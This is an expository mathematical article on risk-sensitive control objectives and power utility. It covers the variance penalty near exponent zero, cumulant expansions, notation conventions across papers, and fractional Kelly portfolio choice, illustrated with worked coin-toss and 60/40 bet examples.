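# Risk-sensitive control and growth-rate utility: power utility near exponent zero and the variance penalty

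## What does the risk-sensitive objective measure?

Risk-sensitive control is a branch of control theory, the mathematics of steering a system through time. It serves decision-makers who care how widely a result may vary as well as how good it is on average. Its central formula turns a random total reward F into a single score:

J_p(F) = (1/p) log E[exp(pF)]

Here E is the expected value (the probability-weighted average of the possible outcomes), log is the natural logarithm, and p is a number that the decision-maker fixes in advance. The formula would divide by zero at p = 0, so J_0(F) is defined as its limit there, which is E[F]. An uncertain reward scores lower than a sure reward with the same average when p is negative, and higher when p is positive.

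The formula came from engineering. QuantEcon's lecture *Robust Permanent Income and Pricing* traces the exponential form to Jacobson (1973), whose work Whittle (1981) generalised to a wider class of systems. Finance took up the idea later, notably in Bielecki and Pliska's *Risk-Sensitive Dynamic Asset Management* (1999), which lets F be the logarithm of a portfolio's value. With that choice, the engineers' objective coincides with the expected power utility of wealth, which economists already knew well.

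### Growth and the logarithm of wealth

Suppose an investor starts with wealth 1 and repeatedly stakes all of it on a fair coin. Heads doubles the investor's wealth and tails halves it, so two heads and a tail leave 2 × 2 × ½ = 2. Because logarithms turn products into sums, each head adds log 2, about 0.693, to log wealth, and each tail subtracts the same amount. Log wealth is therefore a sum of independent steps, so it has the form of a total reward F.

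Dividing this total by the elapsed time gives a growth rate. *Long time asymptotics for optimal investment* (Pham, 2014) likewise defines a portfolio's average growth rate as log wealth at time T divided by T. In the coin game, the expected growth rate is zero, and by the law of large numbers the realised rate approaches zero as the number of tosses grows.

Expected wealth, by contrast, grows by a factor of (2 + ½)/2 = 1.25 with each toss, reaching about 4.9 billion after 100 tosses. The most likely split, fifty heads and fifty tails, leaves the investor with exactly 1. The average is so high because of rare sequences with many more heads than tails. Someone who judges by expected wealth will strongly favor playing, while someone who judges by expected log wealth will be indifferent, because they give different weight to the same outcomes.

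### From utility to the exponent

A utility function U assigns a number to each level of wealth W, and expected utility theory ranks gambles by the average, E[U(W)]. Utility numbers have no natural unit, which makes them hard to interpret, so Backus, Routledge and Zin, in *Exotic Preferences for Macroeconomists*, prefer to work with the certainty equivalent, the sure outcome that gives the same utility as the gamble. It has the same unit as the outcomes. A sure outcome is its own certainty equivalent, so any gap between a gamble's certainty equivalent and its expected outcome is due to risk.

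Power utility is the family U(W) = W^p / p for p ≠ 0. Dividing by p makes utility increase with wealth even when p is negative. Subtracting the constant 1/p from utility changes no ranking and gives (W^p − 1)/p, which tends to log W as p goes to zero, so logarithmic utility is used for p = 0.

Economists measure the curvature of a utility function by its relative risk aversion, −W U″(W)/U′(W). For power utility, U′ = W^(p−1) and U″ = (p − 1)W^(p−2), so relative risk aversion is 1 − p at every level of wealth. Backus and colleagues give the example of an even chance of ending with wealth 1 − a or 1 + a. For small a, the certainty equivalent is below 1 by about (1 − p)a²/2. An investor with p = −1 would therefore give up about one per cent of wealth to avoid an even chance of gaining or losing ten per cent, and an investor with p = 0 would give up about half as much.

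Now let the reward in the risk-sensitive objective be log wealth:

J_p(log W) = (1/p) log E[exp(p log W)]

= (1/p) log E[W^p]

= log (E[W^p])^(1/p)

The second line uses only the identity exp(p log W) = W^p. The quantity inside the last logarithm, (E[W^p])^(1/p), is the power mean of wealth with exponent p. It is also the certainty equivalent of wealth under power utility, because a sure amount m has the same utility as the gamble exactly when m^p = E[W^p]. J_p of log wealth is therefore the logarithm of that certainty equivalent.

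For a fixed p, maximising J_p(log W) is the same problem as maximising expected power utility. Both objectives increase with E[W^p] when p is positive and decrease with it when p is negative, because each contains the factor 1/p. The risk-sensitive form is easier to read because it gives a score in units of log wealth for every exponent.

*Risk sensitive asset allocation* (Bielecki, Pliska and Sherris, 2000) used the identity in the opposite direction. It began with (1/c) log E[V^c] per unit of time, where V is the value of the portfolio. Earlier authors had applied this measure of long-run performance to portfolio problems with a limit on drawdowns. The paper then rewrote V^c as an exponential of log V, so that the techniques of risk-sensitive control would apply. *Risk-sensitive asset management with jump-diffusion price processes* (Davis, 2010) states that the portfolio problem is equivalent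 to maximising power utility.

J_p is the certainty equivalent of F under the exponential utility exp(pF)/p. In the growth problem the exponential acts on log wealth, which makes it power utility of wealth. Economists usually apply exponential utility to wealth itself, which describes a different investor, one who would pay the same number of dollars to avoid a given dollar gamble whether rich or poor. Adding a constant to F adds the same constant to J_p, and adding a constant to log wealth multiplies wealth, so the investor in the growth problem has the same attitude to proportional gambles at every level of wealth. At p = −1, for example, an investor with 1,000 dollars would accept 800 in place of one coin toss that doubles or halves their wealth, and an investor with a million would accept 800,000.

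J_p is also additive over independent rewards. If F is the sum of two independent rewards, the expectation of exp(pF) is the product of the corresponding expectations for each reward. Its logarithm is therefore a sum, and J_p(F) is the sum of the J_p values for the two rewards. J_p for a hundred tosses of the coin is a hundred times J_p for one toss, so J_p per toss works as a risk-adjusted growth rate.

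### Particular values of the exponent

Several familiar averages are power means, and the coin toss shows how far apart they can lie.

| Exponent p | Relative risk aversion | Power mean of wealth | Certainty equivalent of one toss | J_p of log wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | arithmetic mean | 1.25 | 0.223 |
| 0 | 1 | geometric mean | 1.00 | 0 |
| −1 | 2 | harmonic mean | 0.80 | −0.223 |
| −3 | 4 | power mean, exponent −3 | 0.627 | −0.467 |
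| towards −∞ | towards ∞ | worst outcome | 0.50 | −0.693 |

At p = 1 the objective is the logarithm of expected wealth, and the investor is indifferent to risk in wealth. At p = 0 it is expected log wealth, which the Kelly strategy maximises. Bielecki and Pliska consider that criterion too aggressive for most investors, which is why they are interested in negative exponents. At p = −1 the objective is the logarithm of the harmonic mean of wealth, 1/E[1/W].

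As p falls further, the worst outcome dominates the expectation of W^p. At p = −20, a halving of wealth contributes 2^20, more than a million, while a doubling contributes less than a millionth. If the reward has a lowest possible value, J_p approaches that value as p goes to minus infinity. If the reward has no floor, as with a normal distribution, J_p falls without limit. *Risk-averse autonomous systems* (Wang and Chapman, 2021) describes risk-averse control as a bridge between two older approaches, planning for the average outcome and planning for the most harmful one. J_p is one such bridge as p goes from zero to minus infinity.

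"Risk-neutral" is ambiguous here because it can refer to risk in wealth or in log wealth. An investor with p = 0 is neutral towards risk in log wealth but averse to risk in wealth, with relative risk aversion 1. An investor with p between 0 and 1 seeks risk in log wealth but is still averse to risk in wealth. Bielecki and colleagues call p = 0 the "risk null" case, partly because "risk neutral" already has another meaning in asset pricing.

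The effect of possible ruin on the objective also depends on the sign of p. Consider a bet that triples wealth with probability 0.99 and reduces it to zero with probability 0.01. At p = ½, the certainty equivalent is (0.99 × √3)², or about 2.94, slightly below the expected wealth of 2.97. When p is zero or negative, the certainty equivalent is zero and J_p is minus infinity, however small the chance of losing everything. An investor with such an exponent would refuse to stake all their wealth on the bet, but might stake part of it.

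### Why the score never falls as p rises

The numbers in the table rise with p, as they do for every reward F that is not certain. The curve K(p) = log E[exp(pF)] passes through the origin and is convex by Hölder's inequality, meaning that it never bends downwards. J_p = K(p)/p is the slope of the straight line from the origin to the point on the curve at p, and its value at p = 0 is the slope of the curve there, E[F]. Because K is convex, J_p increases with p unless F is certain, in which case it is constant.

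The score can fall steeply as p becomes more negative. Stanford's lecture slides *Linear Exponential Quadratic Regulator* evaluate a controller that minimises the average cost of a noisy linear system. With F equal to minus the cost, the controller's score is −0.32 at p = 0, −0.51 at p = −1.25 and −1.06 at p = −2. The system, the controller and the distribution of costs are the same in all three cases, so the score falls only because a more negative exponent puts more weight on high-cost runs.

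The curve K also contains a description of the reward's distribution. Expanding it in powers of p gives

K(p) = κ₁p + κ₂p²/2 + κ₃p³/6 + κ₄p⁴/24 + …

and statisticians call the numbers κ₁, κ₂ and so on the cumulants of F. The first is the mean and the second the variance. The third measures lopsidedness (it is the skewness before scaling), and the fourth compares the weight of the tails with those of a normal distribution of the same variance.

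For one toss of the coin, E[exp(pF)] = (2^p + 2^(−p))/2. Expanding its logarithm in powers of p gives a mean of 0, a variance of (log 2)², or about 0.480, a third cumulant of 0 because heads and tails are symmetric, and a fourth cumulant of −2(log 2)⁴, or about −0.462. The fourth cumulant is negative because a distribution with two equally likely outcomes has lighter tails than a normal distribution. Cumulants add over independent steps, as J_p does, so the total over 100 tosses has a variance of 48.0 and a fourth cumulant of −46.2.

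A normal distribution has no nonzero cumulants beyond the second. Backus and colleagues work out the case where log consumption is normal with mean κ₁ and variance κ₂. The certainty equivalent is then exp(κ₁ + pκ₂/2), and its logarithm is exactly J_p = κ₁ + pκ₂/2. For other distributions, J_p also depends on higher cumulants, but the mean and variance dominate near p = 0, which gives rise to the variance penalty.

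### Signs and factors in the literature

The same objective appears with different letters, signs and factors of two, so a reader who carries a parameter value from one paper to another can easily get the wrong level of risk aversion. Much of the variation comes from whether a paper maximises rewards or minimises costs. Control theorists usually minimise a cost C. With C = −F and theta = −p, maximising J_p(F) becomes minimising (1/theta) log E[exp(theta C)], and a positive theta is risk-averse. Stanford follows this convention with the letter gamma. Whittle chose the opposite sign, so that minus theta measures risk aversion. Vitale's *Pessimistic Optimal Choice for Risk-averse Agents* (2013) restates Whittle's later formulation with a positive coefficient for risk aversion and an extra factor of one half.

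Conventions also vary in finance. Bielecki and Pliska also include the factor of one half. Davis (2010), in *Asset Management via Risk-Sensitive Stochastic Control*, omits it but keeps the minus sign, and Pham omits both.

| Source | Expression | Translation | Risk-averse in F when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bielecki and Pliska | maximise −(2/θ) log E[exp(−(θ/2) log V)] | θ = −2p | θ > 0 |
| Davis (conference abstract) | maximise −(1/θ) log E[exp(−θF)] | θ = −p | θ > 0 |
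| Pham | maximise (1/θ) log E[exp(θ log W)], per unit of time | θ = p | θ < 0 |
| QuantEcon | maximise (2/σ) log E[exp(σU/2)], one period at a time | σ = 2p | σ < 0 |
| Stanford | minimise (1/γ) log E[exp(γC)] | γ = −p | γ > 0 |
| Vitale, after Whittle | minimise log E[exp(ρC/2)] | ρ = −2p | ρ > 0 |

Relative risk aversion does not depend on the notation, so it is a useful check when translating between conventions. It equals 1 + θ/2 for Bielecki and Pliska, 1 + θ in the abstract by Davis, and 1 − θ for Pham. An investor with relative risk aversion 4, and so with p = −3, therefore has θ = 6, 3 and −3 respectively.

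The normal case provides a second check: after translation, the coefficient on the variance of F must be p/2. Two of the printed formulas fail this check. Davis's slides start with the same expression as Bielecki and Pliska but give the variance a coefficient of θ/2 instead of the correct θ/4. A few slides later, they switch to the version without the factor of two, for which θ/2 would be right. Pham's survey omits a factor of one half in the general expansion but includes it in the worked example with a single stock.

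## Why does a variance penalty appear when the exponent is near zero?

When the exponent is close to zero, pF is small for all but extreme outcomes, so the first few terms of a power series describe exp(pF) well. Averaging that series over the outcomes gives

E[exp(pF)] = 1 + p E[F] + (p²/2) E[F²] + …

Now write x for everything after the 1. The logarithm of 1 + x is x − x²/2 + …, and up to order p² the only contribution from x² is p²(E[F])². Hence

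log E[exp(pF)] = p E[F] + (p²/2) (E[F²] − (E[F])²) + …

The last bracket is the variance of F. Dividing by p leaves

J_p(F) = E[F] + (p/2) Var(F) + …

with an error of order p². For a negative exponent the second term is a deduction, the variance penalty.

This derivation is standard. *Beyond Expectation* (2026) gives it for the total reward in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error. Van den Broek, Wiegerinck and Kappen (2012), in *Risk Sensitive Path Integral Control*, do the same for the cost of a noisy system, where risk aversion adds a multiple of the variance to the quantity they minimise. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023), in *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria*, trace the objective to Howard and Matheson (1972), a year before Jacobson's paper. They also remark that the exponential form is easier to handle mathematically than the variance it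 approximates.

The higher terms are easier to find for the centred reward G = F − E[F]. J_p shifts by the same constant as F, so adding E[F] back at the end gives the score of F. Because G has mean zero, its series has no term in p:

E[exp(pG)] = 1 + (p²/2) E[G²] + (p³/6) E[G³] + (p⁴/24) E[G⁴] + …

Up to order p⁴, taking the logarithm changes only the last of these terms, by subtracting (p⁴/8)(E[G²])². Dividing by p and restoring the mean gives

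J_p(F) = E[F] + (p/2) Var(F) + (p²/6) κ₃ + (p³/24) κ₄ + …

where κ₃ = E[G³] and κ₄ = E[G⁴] − 3 Var(F)². These are the third and fourth cumulants.

The variance term changes sign with p, so risk-averse decision-makers dislike variance and risk-seeking ones like it. The third-cumulant term contains p², so both prefer a reward whose long tail is on the upper side. The fourth-cumulant term contains p³, so they disagree again about heavy tails. Some economists keep the whole series. Martin (2013), in *Consumption-Based Asset Pricing with Higher Cumulants*, uses the full curve log E[exp(pF)] to extend a standard asset-pricing model beyond normally distributed log consumption.

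The series exists only if E[exp(pF)] is finite for exponents on both sides of zero. A bet with any chance of total ruin violates this condition. Wang and Chapman impose a similar condition to prove the simpler fact that J_p tends to E[F].

### A bet worked through

Suppose an investor with wealth 1 stakes one tenth of it on an even-money bet that wins with probability 0.6. Final wealth is 1.1 or 0.9, so its natural logarithm F is 0.09531 or −0.10536. F has mean 0.01504, variance 0.00966, third cumulant −0.000388 and fourth cumulant −0.000171.

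At p = −1 the exact score depends only on the average of 1/W, which is 0.6/1.1 + 0.4/0.9 = 98/99. So J_p is log(99/98), or 0.01015, and the investor values the bet as much as a sure gain of about 1.02 per cent. At p = 1 the exact score is the logarithm of expected wealth, log 1.02.

| Terms included | Score at p = −1 | Score at p = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| mean | 0.015042 | 0.015042 |
| mean and variance | 0.010210 | 0.019874 |
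| with the third cumulant | 0.010145 | 0.019810 |
| with the fourth cumulant | 0.010152 | 0.019802 |
| exact | 0.010152 | 0.019803 |

At p = −1, the variance accounts for nearly all of the gap between the mean and the exact score. The two-term value, 0.01021, is about 0.5% too high. Adding the third cumulant lowers it by 0.000065, which slightly overcorrects but cuts the error to about an eighth.

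The third cumulant is negative because the bet wins more often than it loses, so a loss is 0.120 below the mean and a win is 0.080 above it. This negative skew lowers the score by the same amount at p = 1 and p = −1.

The per-round figures stay the same in repeated play at the same fraction of wealth, because cumulants add over independent rounds. *On Feedback Control in Kelly Betting* (2020) derives this for the variance of log growth. After 100 rounds the exact score at p = −1 is 1.015 and the two-term score is 1.021, so the total error is 100 times the error for one round. This is why Bielecki and colleagues warn that the error in the expansion, though of second order in the exponent, typically also depends on the length of the horizon.

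*Risk-Constrained Kelly Gambling* (2016) puts the two-term formula to use in a different way. To limit the risk that wealth falls far below its starting level, the paper restricts the gambler to bets with J_p ≥ 0 for a chosen negative p. Near p = 0 this becomes a ceiling on the ratio of variance to mean growth:

Var(F)/E[F] ≤ 2/(−p)

The 60/40 bet has a ratio of 0.643, so it meets the approximate condition for exponents down to −3.11. The exact condition fails a little earlier, at about −3.03. As the exponent goes to minus infinity, the exact condition rules out every bet that can lose money.

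### Expected utility and the raw second moment

The same investor could skip the logarithm and expand power utility itself. Since W^p = exp(pF),

E[(W^p − 1)/p] = E[F] + (p/2) E[F²] + (p²/6) E[F³] + …

The second term now contains E[F²], the raw second moment, which equals the variance plus the square of the mean. To see where that square goes, let u stand for the expected utility on the left. Then E[W^p] = 1 + pu, and

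J_p = (1/p) log(1 + pu) = u − (p/2) u² + …

To first order u is E[F], so the correction −(p/2)u² subtracts (p/2)(E[F])², which turns the raw second moment into the variance. The variance therefore appears only when the logarithm converts expected utility into a certainty equivalent in units of log wealth.

The two forms rank every pair of gambles the same way before truncation. But cutting each series after two terms drops different quantities, so the shortened forms can rank outcomes differently even when there is no risk. At p = −1, the shortened utility is E[F] − E[F²]/2. It gives 0.495 to a sure tripling of wealth and 0.425 to a sure quadrupling, so it ranks the smaller gain higher. The variance form gives log 3 and log 4, which are exactly right because a sure outcome has no variance.

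Using the raw second moment in place of the variance can cause trouble even without large gains. If the investor starts with wealth w instead of 1, F becomes F + log w. This changes neither the variance nor how full expected power utility ranks proportional gambles. But the raw second moment changes by 2(log w)E[F] + (log w)², and the first term depends on the gamble.

At p = −1, the 60/40 bet raises the shortened utility by 0.0101 when starting wealth is 1 but lowers it by 0.0003 when starting wealth is 2. An investor using this formula would therefore accept the bet with a fortune recorded as 1, but refuse it if the same fortune were recorded as 2 in a unit of money half the size. The choice of unit matters because the raw second moment measures the spread of log wealth around zero, which is the log of one unit. The variance doesn't depend on the unit because it measures spread around the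 mean, which shifts with log wealth when the unit changes.

Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz describe a criterion, which they call the optimised certainty equivalent, that does this centring without a logarithm. A decision-maker draws a sure amount η from the reward F in advance, values the remainder F − η with a utility function U, and chooses η to maximise η + E[U(F − η)]. With the quadratic utility U(t) = t − t²/2, this expression equals E[F] − E[(F − η)²]/2. Its maximum is at η = E[F] and equals E[F] − Var(F)/2, the two-term formula at p = −1. The quadratic stops rising at t = 1, and Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz hold utility constant beyond that point, so the result holds only if F never exceeds its mean by more than 1.

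### The slope as a relative entropy

There is another way to reach the variance penalty, which also explains how J_p behaves away from zero. With K(p) = log E[exp(pF)], the objective is K(p)/p, and its derivative is

dJ_p/dp = (p K′(p) − K(p)) / p²

The numerator can be interpreted using a reweighted version of the original probability distribution P. To get this new distribution, P_p, we multiply the probability of each outcome by exp(pF) and divide by E[exp(pF)] so that the new probabilities sum to one. If p is negative, the reweighting shifts probability towards low rewards. The mean of F under P_p is K′(p).

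The relative entropy of P_p from P, written D(P_p‖P), is the average under P_p of the logarithm of the ratio of new to old probability. For each outcome that logarithm is pF − K(p), so its average is pK′(p) − K(p), the numerator above. Therefore

dJ_p/dp = D(P_p‖P) / p²

Raginsky and Sason (2015), in *Concentration of Measure Inequalities and Their Communication and Information-Theoretic Applications*, use this identity to bound the probability that a random quantity is far from its mean, a technique called the Herbst argument. According to *Concentration of Measure Inequalities in Information Theory, Communications and Coding* (2012), the idea comes from an unpublished 1975 letter from I. Herbst to L. Gross. *Entropy method for the left tail* uses the argument with negative exponents, the risk-averse case here, to bound the probability of unusually low values.

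Relative entropy is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions agree. For p ≠ 0 they agree only if F is certain. This confirms that J_p rises with p for every uncertain reward. The entropy formula also gives the rate of increase, which is high where a small change in p greatly distorts the probabilities.

The slope at zero follows from the second derivative of K, which is the variance of F under the reweighted distribution. Write Var_s(F) for that variance at exponent s. A formula due to Maurer, which Raginsky and Sason reproduce, expresses the relative entropy as a double integral of these variances. Changing the order of integration reduces it to

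D(P_p‖P) = ∫₀^p s Var_s(F) ds

For small p, Var_s(F) is close to Var(F) throughout the range, so the integral is close to p² Var(F)/2. Dividing by p² gives a slope of Var(F)/2 at zero, which agrees with the series.

For the 60/40 bet at p = −1, reweighting lowers the probability of winning from 0.6 to 54/98, or 0.551. The relative entropy is 0.00494, which is also the slope of the score because p² = 1. At p = 0 the slope is half the variance, 0.00483. The two exponents are 1 apart, so the average slope between them is the difference between the exact scores, 0.01504 − 0.01015 = 0.00489, which lies between the two slopes.

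The slope steepens because the reweighted odds are closer to even, where a bet with two fixed outcomes has its largest variance. The variance rises from 0.00966 to 0.00996 as p goes from 0 to −1. The third cumulant is the rate at which the reweighted variance changes with p at zero, so its negative sign here means that the variance rises as p falls below zero.

Raginsky and Sason prove that a random quantity confined to an interval of length L has a variance of at most L²/4. If F lies in such an interval, reweighting cannot move it outside, so the slope of J_p is at most L²/8 at every exponent. In the bet, L is log 1.1 − log 0.9, and L²/8 is 0.00503. Someone who knew only the mean and the two outcomes could therefore conclude that the score at p = −1 is at least 0.01001.

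### Exactness for normal log wealth

The reweighting also explains why the two-term formula is exact when F is normal. With mean μ and variance σ², the density of F is proportional to exp(−(F − μ)²/(2σ²)). Multiplying by exp(pF) and completing the square gives another normal density, with mean μ + pσ² and the same variance. The reweighted variance is σ² at every exponent, the relative entropy is p²σ²/2, and the slope of J_p is always σ²/2. J_p is therefore the straight line μ + (p/2)σ² for all p, not only for p near zero.

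Expected utility has no such simple form. *Optimal Diversification and Leverage in a Utility-Based Portfolio Allocation Approach* (2025) calculates it for wealth whose logarithm is normal. In terms of p, the result is (exp(pμ + p²σ²/2) − 1)/p, which has infinitely many terms when expanded in powers of p. Truncating the expansion after the raw second moment therefore leaves an error, even though the variance form is exact for this distribution.

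The same paper considers an investor who is unsure of μ and models it as normal with mean μ₀ and variance σ₀². Log wealth is still normal, with variance σ² + σ₀², so J_p = μ₀ + (p/2)(σ² + σ₀²). Uncertainty about average growth carries the same penalty as an equal amount of ordinary variance. If the investor is also unsure of σ², log wealth is generally no longer normal, and J_p again depends on the higher cumulants.

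In portfolio theory the exact case arises from geometric Brownian motion, the standard model of an asset price with a constant average rate of return m (its drift) and a constant volatility s. Log wealth is normal at every date, and Bielecki and Pliska find that the objective per unit of time is exactly

m − s²/2 + (p/2)s²

The deduction of s²/2 is the same for every investor, because it converts the average rate of return into expected log growth. Only the last term depends on the exponent. With a drift of 6 per cent a year and a volatility of 20 per cent, expected log growth is 4 per cent. The score is 2 per cent at p = −1 and −2 per cent at p = −3. At p = 1 the two variance terms cancel, so the score is 6 per cent, the growth rate of expected wealth.

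## How much growth does a negative exponent give up, and how much variance does it remove?

The exact formula for geometric Brownian motion applies to an asset the investor already holds. Usually the investor also decides how much of it to hold. Suppose a safe asset has a constant return r, and a risky asset has an expected return of r + m and volatility s, so that m is the expected excess return. Let x be the share of wealth in the risky asset. The investor trades continually to keep x constant. If x is above 1, the investor borrows at the safe rate to buy more of the risky asset.

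Wealth then follows a geometric Brownian motion too, with drift r + xm and volatility xs. Brockwell (2021), in *Fractional Growth Portfolio Investment*, derives an expected log growth of r + xm − x²s²/2 and a variance of x²s², both per unit of time. Adding (p/2) times the variance gives the objective per unit of time:

r + xm − x²s²/2 + (p/2)x²s² = r + xm − (1 − p)x²s²/2

When p is negative, the last term on the right combines two deductions. The first, x²s²/2, converts average return into expected log growth. The second, −(p/2)x²s², is the variance penalty, and it equals the first at p = −1. Brockwell illustrates the first deduction with a 10 per cent loss followed by a 10 per cent gain, which leaves 99 per cent of the original wealth. With twice the exposure, a 20 per cent loss and a 20 per cent gain leave 96 per cent, so the shortfall is four times as large.

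### The optimal share

The gain xm is proportional to the share, while the deductions grow with its square. For any exponent below 1 there is therefore a best share, where the derivative m − (1 − p)xs² is zero:

x = m / ((1 − p)s²)

The optimal share at p = 0 is the Kelly share, m/s². At other exponents it is the Kelly share multiplied by c = 1/(1 − p), the reciprocal of relative risk aversion. A negative exponent therefore gives a fractional Kelly strategy, such as half Kelly at p = −1. *The Kelly growth optimal strategy with a stop-loss rule* (2013) inverts this relation to show that an investor who holds a fraction c of the Kelly position behaves as if p were 1 − 1/c.

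Econ-ARK's *Portfolio Choice with CRRA Utility (Merton-Samuelson)* credits the solution to separate 1969 papers by Merton and Samuelson. The investor cannot do better by varying the share over time. Pham finds the same optimum when the share may respond to everything the investor has observed. These results require m and s to be constant, and the solution is different when expected returns change over time.

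With several risky assets, the exponent scales the whole Kelly portfolio without changing the mix of risky assets, a result that *Optimal Betting* (Hakobyan and Lototsky, 2025) attributes to Merton. Using tax-adjusted returns on a US stock fund and a Treasury bond fund from 2001 to 2021, and a safe rate of zero, Brockwell estimates that the Kelly strategy would put 2.89 times the investor's wealth into stocks and 3.78 times into bonds. An investor would have to divide both positions by 6.67 to hold the same mix without borrowing, which corresponds to an exponent of −5.67.

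### Growth and variance as percentages of Kelly

Substituting the optimal share into the formulas for growth and variance gives

growth above the safe rate = (m/s)²(c − c²/2)

variance = (m/s)²c²

The Sharpe ratio m/s, the excess return per unit of volatility, scales both quantities by the same factor, so their sizes relative to their values under the Kelly strategy depend only on the exponent.

| Exponent p | Fraction of Kelly, c | Excess growth, % of Kelly | Variance, % of Kelly |
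|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2 | 0 | 400 |
| 1/3 | 1.5 | 75 | 225 |
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 99 | 83 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 75 | 25 |
| −2 | 0.33 | 56 | 11 |
| −4 | 0.2 | 36 | 4 |

Lowering p from 0 to −1 gives up a quarter of the excess growth and removes three quarters of the variance. Lowering it further to −4 gives up another 39 percentage points of growth but removes only 21 more percentage points of variance, because little variance is left to remove.

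As an example, an investor invests 100,000 dollars for twenty years when the excess return is 5 per cent a year, volatility is 20 per cent and the safe rate is 2 per cent. The low and high outcomes below are one standard deviation of log wealth from the median, so final wealth has about a one in six chance of falling below the low figure and the same chance of exceeding the high one.

| Exponent p | Risky share | Growth per year | Volatility | Low outcome | Median | High outcome |
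|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| safe asset only | 0% | 2.00% | 0% | 149,000 | 149,000 | 149,000 |
| −4 | 25% | 3.13% | 5% | 149,000 | 187,000 | 234,000 |
| −1 | 62.5% | 4.34% | 12.5% | 136,000 | 238,000 | 417,000 |
| 0 | 125% | 5.13% | 25% | 91,000 | 279,000 | 853,000 |
| 1/2 | 250% | 2.00% | 50% | 16,000 | 149,000 | 1,396,000 |

Compared with the Kelly investor, the investor with p = −1 gives up about 41,000 dollars at the median and gains about 45,000 at the low end. This investor values the 62.5 per cent portfolio as much as a sure return of 3.56 per cent a year, but values the Kelly portfolio no more than the safe asset. At the Kelly share of 125 per cent, the excess return adds 6.25 points a year, and the two deductions of 3.125 points each cancel it. For every exponent below 1, the objective is a parabola in x that returns to the safe rate at twice the investor's own optimal share.

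Econ-ARK points out another surprising consequence of the formula, which is that the optimal portfolio becomes less volatile when the risky asset becomes more volatile and its excess return stays the same. When s rises from 20 to 25 per cent, the investor with p = −1 cuts the risky share from 62.5 to 40 per cent, and the portfolio's volatility falls from 12.5 to 10 per cent. The investor more than offsets the extra risk because each unit of risk now earns less.

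### Why the first steps below zero are cheap

Expected growth is highest at the Kelly share, and its curve is flat there, so investing a slightly smaller share lowers growth very little. Variance is still rising with the share at that point, so the same small reduction lowers variance roughly in proportion.

In the constant-coefficient problem, the investor loses a fraction (1 − c)² of the excess growth and removes a fraction 1 − c² of the variance. For exponents p slightly below zero, c is about 1 + p, so the fraction of growth lost is about p² and the fraction of variance removed is about −2p. At p = −0.1, the investor loses 0.8 per cent of the excess growth and removes 17 per cent of the variance.

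This trade-off between growth and variance doesn't depend on Brownian motion. Hakobyan and Lototsky study a gambler who stakes a fixed fraction of wealth on independent rounds of the same bet. They prove that the variance of log growth, if finite, always increases with the fraction staked. Staking slightly less than the Kelly fraction therefore reduces variance while giving up very little growth, whatever the odds.

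As the exponent rises above zero, expected growth falls from its peak while variance keeps rising. At p = 1/3 the excess growth is the same as at p = −1, but the variance is nine times as large. At p = 1/2 the investor holds twice the Kelly share and expected growth equals the safe rate, and at higher exponents it falls below that rate.

Thorp (2006), in *The Kelly Criterion in Blackjack Sports Betting, and the Stock Market*, gives a similar result for an even-money bet that wins with probability 0.53. The Kelly stake is 6 per cent of wealth, and the growth rate falls to zero at 11.97 per cent. If a gambler keeps staking more than that, their wealth tends to zero with probability one. At exactly 11.97 per cent, wealth swings between arbitrarily large and arbitrarily small values.

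The stop-loss paper goes too far in concluding that a rational investor would never exceed the Kelly position unless some constraint forced them to. An investor with p = 1/2 is still averse to risk in wealth, and consistently maximises the expected square root of wealth. In the money example, their expected wealth grows at 14.5 per cent a year, against 8.25 per cent for the Kelly investor. But they can't claim to be trading safety for growth in log wealth, because they get less of both than the Kelly investor.

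### The growth-variance frontier

Imagine a graph with variance V on the horizontal axis and excess growth on the vertical axis. Eliminating c from the two formulas gives the curve

excess growth = (m/s)√V − V/2

The curve rises vertically from the origin, flattens to a peak at the Kelly strategy, and falls back to zero at four times the Kelly variance. The part from the origin to the peak is the efficient frontier, where more growth requires more variance. An investor with a negative exponent p picks the point where the slope of the curve is −p/2, which is the amount of growth the investor will give up to remove one more unit of variance. This amount is 0.05 at p = −0.1 and 2 at p = −4.

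Bielecki and Pliska (2003), in *Economic Properties of the Risk Sensitive Criterion for Portfolio Management*, accordingly describe the risk-sensitive criterion as a trade-off between average return and average volatility. Pham describes it as maximising expected growth subject to a constraint on variance. Hakobyan and Lototsky connect the two descriptions by maximising growth minus γ times variance, which is the two-term formula with γ = −p/2. The same γ is the Lagrange multiplier for a ceiling on variance, and every fractional Kelly strategy is the solution for some ceiling.

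In the money example, a volatility ceiling of 10 per cent gives c = 0.10/0.25 = 0.4, a risky share of 50 per cent and a matching exponent of 1 − 1/0.4 = −1.5. A ceiling above the Kelly volatility of 25 per cent has no effect, so it corresponds to p = 0.

The match between the exponent and the volatility ceiling holds only for one set of market conditions. If the excess return doubles to 10 per cent, an investor with a fixed exponent of −1.5 doubles the risky share to 100 per cent, which raises volatility to 20 per cent. An investor with a fixed volatility ceiling of 10 per cent keeps the share at 50 per cent and now behaves as if p were −4. A fund that caps its volatility will therefore act more risk-averse when opportunities are better.

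The match also requires the frontier to be concave, meaning that it bends downwards throughout, as it does here. Suppose instead an investor must choose one of three options and cannot mix them. The safe option has no excess growth and no variance, the middle one has excess growth of 1 per cent and a variance of 0.03, and the riskiest has 3 per cent and 0.06. With a variance ceiling of 0.04, the investor picks the middle option. No penalty proportional to variance leads to that choice, because any such penalty small enough to make the middle option better than the safe one makes the riskiest better still.

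*Phase transitions in optimal strategies for betting* (2020) penalises the standard deviation of the long-run growth rate instead of its variance. In the constant-coefficient problem this leaves the frontier unchanged, since both measures rank portfolios in the same order, but it changes which portfolio on the frontier an investor chooses. With a penalty of λ per unit of annual standard deviation, the optimal fraction of Kelly is 1 − λ/(m/s), so the investor holds none of the risky asset if its Sharpe ratio, m/s, is below λ. With a variance penalty, an investor always holds some of an asset with a positive excess return, because the variance of a very small position is negligible compared with its return.

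### Optimal stakes in bets with two outcomes

The 60/40 bet shows how much of this carries over when log wealth is not normal. A gambler who stakes a fraction f ends each round with 1 + f or 1 − f. Setting the derivative of expected power utility to zero gives

0.6(1 + f)^(p−1) = 0.4(1 − f)^(p−1)

and rearranging and taking logs gives

log((1 + f)/(1 − f)) = c log 1.5

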